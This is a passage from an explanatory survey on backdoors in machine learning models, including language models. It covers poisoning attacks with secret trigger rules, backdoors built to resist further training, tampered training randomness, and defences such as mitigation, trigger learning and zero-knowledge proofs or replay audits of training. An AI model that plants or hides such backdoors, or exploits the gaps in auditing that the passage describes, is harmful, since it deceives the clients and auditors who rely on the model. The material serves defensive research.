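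No efficient defence strategy works for general programs of practical size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can obfuscate a pseudorandom function and flip its answer on the trigger. Even given the code and the trigger, the defender cannot tell that anything has changed. This worst-case result does not show that ordinary trained networks are undefendable. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a defence exists for the narrower class of programs that run in very few parallel steps.

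### Why encryption is easier to clean

A reverse firewall and a mitigator both use randomness to remove an attacker's influence without looking for it. The firewall has an easier task because the specification of ElGamal fixes the algebra needed to turn any valid ElGamal ciphertext into a random encryption of the same message. The result is exact, no matter how often the user's machine deviates from the specification.

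A loan classifier has no such specification. It is an empirical question whether applicants' chances of repayment are close to a polynomial in their age and income, and they may not be. A mitigator also randomises its queries to the model, whereas the firewall randomises a finished output. This is more like the masking that Russell and colleagues used to give an untrusted encryption program only random inputs. They needed a watchdog to confirm that the program worked on most random inputs, and a mitigator needs an accuracy test for the same reason.

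### Repairs for realistic models

In an April 2026 lecture, Vafa still listed basic questions as open, including what structure mitigation requires, how well it would work in practice, and whether natural language has the necessary property. A sum can be split into random sums, but there is no known general way to answer a prompt by combining a model's answers to random, unrelated prompts.

There is some theoretical support for repairing generative models without detection, though it comes from work on adversarial inputs rather than planted backdoors. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detecting such inputs with using extra computation to correct the model's outputs. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), they showed that detection is strictly harder for some generative tasks.

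Training a model a little further can completely fail to erase a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with a modest increase in size, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights. A buyer who tried further training would at least notice that it had no effect.

Other repairs edit the weights. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes a direction in a language model's internal activity that it links to the backdoor. In a test on a backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers, simply removing this direction made the attack succeed less often but raised harmful responses by 14 points. The full method cut that increase to about 6 points. Editing the early layers as well removed the backdoor completely and raised harmful responses by about 2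 points, but increased the loss of capability from 0.2% to around 4%. Because the method must first locate the backdoor's direction, it is not mitigation in the sense defined here.

It can also be hard to tell what a repair has achieved. *TARE* (2026) applied the same repairs to backdoored image models and to matching models trained without poisoned data. In one benchmark, the repair lowered the clean model's score by about 2 points. Removing the backdoor accounted for only 0.36 points more, with a margin of error that included zero. Whether a method removed the backdoor depended on the setting.

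These practical methods are not guaranteed to work against every attacker. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of published defences, found that only about 58% of them consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. A secure mitigator, by contrast, must work on every sufficiently accurate model, including one designed by someone who knows exactly how the mitigator works.

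## What an auditor of a model can test or verify

Secure mitigation works only for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure. For other tasks, an auditor can test the finished model or check how the trainer produced it. Both approaches have counterparts in cryptography, where watchdogs test software and a self-guarding wrapper can require proof that a program ran correctly.

### Testing without a specification

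A watchdog tests a program against its specification, but a loan classifier has no specification to test against. The bank can compare the model's decisions with what happened to past borrowers, but this measures only how often the model is right on typical applications. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that random spot checks miss wrong answers on rare inputs. Cryptographers handle this by masking inputs, which works for loan applications only if the classification task has the structure that masking requires.

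An auditor can still set some requirements in advance. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a test for language models whose owners keep the weights secret:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how it scores on a safety test, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts.
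4. The trainer runs the model on them and gives a zero-knowledge proof of the result.

The trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the test because they commit first. For a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

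This is the closest current methods come to testing a language model against a specification, but it is only analogous to a watchdog's test. The auditor's requirement covers a score on some texts, not the correct answer to every prompt. A backdoored model that behaves normally on those texts gets the same score and an equally valid proof.

### Backdoors installed by poisoned data

Auditors have better prospects if the attacker could influence only the training data. In a typical *poisoning* attack, the attacker adds examples that pair inputs containing a trigger with the response the attacker wants. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asked whether such an attacker could install a trigger rule that nobody else can work out, much as nobody without the secret key can produce valid signatures.

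If a trigger rule enters training only through labels that mark each example as a trigger or not, no efficient training procedure can install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples. The training procedure would itself be an efficient method for learning the rule. Suppose the attacker installs a rule with 10,000 labelled examples. A defender who has 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training procedure, give the resulting model any input, and see whether it produces the attacker's response. The defender's model then predicts triggers as accurately as the attacker's model does.

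Basing the rule on a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model further to answer triggers with a fixed phrase. The defender trained another copy of the original model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples.

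One experiment used lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 and compared two kinds of secret rule. Under the single-position rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the weighted-sum rule, each number is multiplied by a secret weight, and the list is a trigger if the sum of the results leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. For example, with just two numbers and weights of 300 and 700, the list (2, 3) gives a sum of 2,700 and a remainder of 652, so it is a trigger. The list (2, 4) gives a sum of 3,400 and a remainder of 328, so it is not.

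The table gives the range across the four models when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models memorised many of the weighted-sum examples but learned nothing that worked on new lists. Because the experiment used only 16 numbers, it shows the limits of ordinary training but not of every possible algorithm.

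In another experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained all of a set of one to ten secret strings. Kaneko tried six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000 and recorded how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%. The attacker's and defender's medians were always either the same or adjacent sample sizes. The defender was also about as accurate as the attacker on three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's between 80% and 88%.

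All this assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests that they could come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or from investigating an incident. A bank that has just bought a classifier may have no examples, and white-box access does not supply them. If the only trigger is a random 128-bit string, the rule is very easy to learn from an example, but testers are unlikely to find one.

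Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the backdoored model, using Piccolo, a method that searches for text likely to produce a given response. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. Rules with three to eight strings needed samples about one size larger, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search targeted the attacker's exact phrase, which a real auditor might not know.

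The theorem does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, optimise the training inputs using a secret key, or tamper with the random numbers used in training, so it cannot be used to reconstruct the cryptographic backdoors of 2022.

### Who picks the random numbers

The random-features backdoor depends only on tampered random numbers, which no efficient test can distinguish from untampered ones. The client therefore has to control the source of the random numbers.

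Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to machine learning themselves, so it is more than an analogy. They discuss *verified delegation*, in which the trainer proves that they ran the agreed method correctly, and list three ways to guarantee the random numbers as well:

- The client supplies the numbers.
- The trainer proves that they generated the numbers properly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

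The servers can use a coin-flipping protocol, which Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. In a simple version, each server commits to a random string, then all the servers reveal their strings, and the XOR of the strings supplies the training randomness. The commitments prevent the last server from choosing its string after seeing the others. As with a row of reverse firewalls, only one participant needs to be honest, although the protocol needs a rule for servers that withhold their strings.

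A client can block the random-features backdoor completely by supplying the random numbers and making sure that the trainer uses them, because the attack changes only those numbers. This also blocks the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues, which changes only how the trainer generates the first layer. Neither method changes the random layer during training, so the client could check that the trainer used the numbers by comparing them with the finished layer, without any cryptographic proof. For Bogdanov and colleagues' clothing network, this would mean comparing 200,704 weights. The client should supply the numbers only after the trainer has fixed the data and the method, so that the trainer cannot adapt either to the numbers.

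Training changes every weight in most networks, which makes such a direct comparison impossible. The trainer can instead compute all the random numbers from a short seed with a fixed generator. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing proofs of training as covering the whole process from the data and a random seed to the final model. A trainer who chooses the seed can try many and keep the one they prefer, as the NSA could have done with the NIST curves. If only a tiny share of seeds produce a useful hidden pattern, the trainer has little chance of finding one, but it is still safer for the client to choose the seed.

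Goldwasser and colleagues name two limits of verified delegation. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model, and the approach suits only clients who know which training method they want and are buying computing power to run it. A client who relies on the trainer's expertise also lets the trainer choose the method, and the researchers left this harder case open.

A client could train the finished model a little further to disrupt any backdoor, but "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can make a network immune to this. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the result. If a network contains three copies of a yes/no classifier and takes a majority vote, changing one weight in one copy never changes the outcome, so gradient descent leaves every weight as it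 is, including those of the backdoor. Most natural versions of the signature-based backdoor already resist further training in this way.

### Proofs of training

Published work also applies verifiable computation to machine learning. In a zero-knowledge *proof of training*, the trainer commits to a dataset and a model and proves to the client that the agreed program produces that model from that data, without revealing anything else about either. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early versions handled only simple models, such as logistic regression and decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

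Training is much harder to prove for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares current systems. Of these, VeriLoRA proves training steps for the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, but it covers only a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps on one processor would take almost three days.

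The proof takes a lot of computing resources because it has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the system handles one layer at a time. The proofs also use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI processors normally round their results, so current systems prove a version of the training calculation that has been converted to whole numbers.

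In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the client receives a proof that fails, except with negligible probability, if the trainer uses a forbidden example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the agreed settings.

Existing systems are far from covering the *pre-training* (the long initial training run) of the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would have an overhead of about 500,000 times, and proposes a design with less overhead. The trainer commits to intermediate results during the run, an independent device records the traffic between machines, and an auditor later demands proofs for randomly chosen steps. The paper estimates that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about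 36 months. These are projections for an unbuilt system, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parts for each input.

### Repeating parts of the run

If the trainer can reveal the data and weights, an auditor can repeat some training steps and compare the results. Rounding makes the comparison difficult. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each 1,004 rounds to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the auditor can get different weights even if the trainer was honest.

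In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this by fixing the order of every operation. They pre-trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters and published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so the trainer cannot pick individual numbers. Training took about five times as long as with optimised standard software. One person cannot practically repeat the whole run, so the designers rely on many volunteers to check different steps.

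Checking a random sample of training updates can reduce the computation needed for verification. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats about 1% of the updates. Tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and in a reference run at the largest size, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, an attacker who tampers with 500 updates escapes less than 1% of the time, but one who tampers with only ten escapes about 90% of the time. In the paper's tests, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

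The person checking the record needs the initial state of the training run, so a client worried about tampered randomness also has to know who generated that state. The fast version also depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. A trainer who reverse-engineered the program might be able to forge the record, so clients have reason to be cautious about this assumption.

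*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies random checks to fine-tuning when the client supplies the data and instructions. It lists manipulated randomness among the threats and records the random number generator's state with every checkpoint. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it reproduced 2,100 steps exactly. However, checking 10 of 200 steps has only a 5% chance of selecting the altered step if there is one, and a 41% chance of selecting at least one if there are ten.

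To improve these odds, their auditor concentrates on steps where the model's error or weights changed by an unusual amount. This cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two cases where the trainer had changed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When the trainer had skipped updates that did not look unusual, the audit took 38% longer than one with random checks. The researchers also set the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, and a real auditor would not know this.

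A client can also pay several companies to run the same training. In *Verde* (2025), a referee settles any disagreement by having the companies repeat small parts of the computation. The client gets the right result if at least one company is honest. The total cost is at least two but less than ten times that of a single run.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training can show that the trainer used the stated data, but not that the data are harmless. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attackers who choose or forge the dataset, and says this is consistent with other work on proofs of training. Xia and colleagues' *ReplayAudit* likewise does not cover harmful data that the trainer has declared. Auditors of OPEN-1B can detect undisclosed data, but Donaghy and colleagues note that this does not remove biases that come from the declared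 data, and that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Each of OPEN-1B's main training steps used about 4.7 million tokens, far too many for anyone to read.

Verification still narrows the attacker's options. If the client controls the randomness and verifies the program and every training step, a trainer cannot write a backdoor directly into the weights and has to introduce it through the data. Kaneko's theorem then applies if the trigger rule enters only through labels. A published dataset would contain the trigger examples that the theorem requires, although the auditor would still have to identify them. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the dataset private, so the auditor cannot search it for those examples.

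The problem can also be in the agreed program itself, as it was in the Dual EC specification. A trainer who writes the training program can include a backdoor and then truthfully prove that they ran the program. Similarly, a proof of fine-tuning doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original model, because it takes that model as given.

Customers who use a model over the internet also need to know that the company is running the model the auditor checked. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this too. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a text of 2,048 tokens. A newer system on their list, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model.
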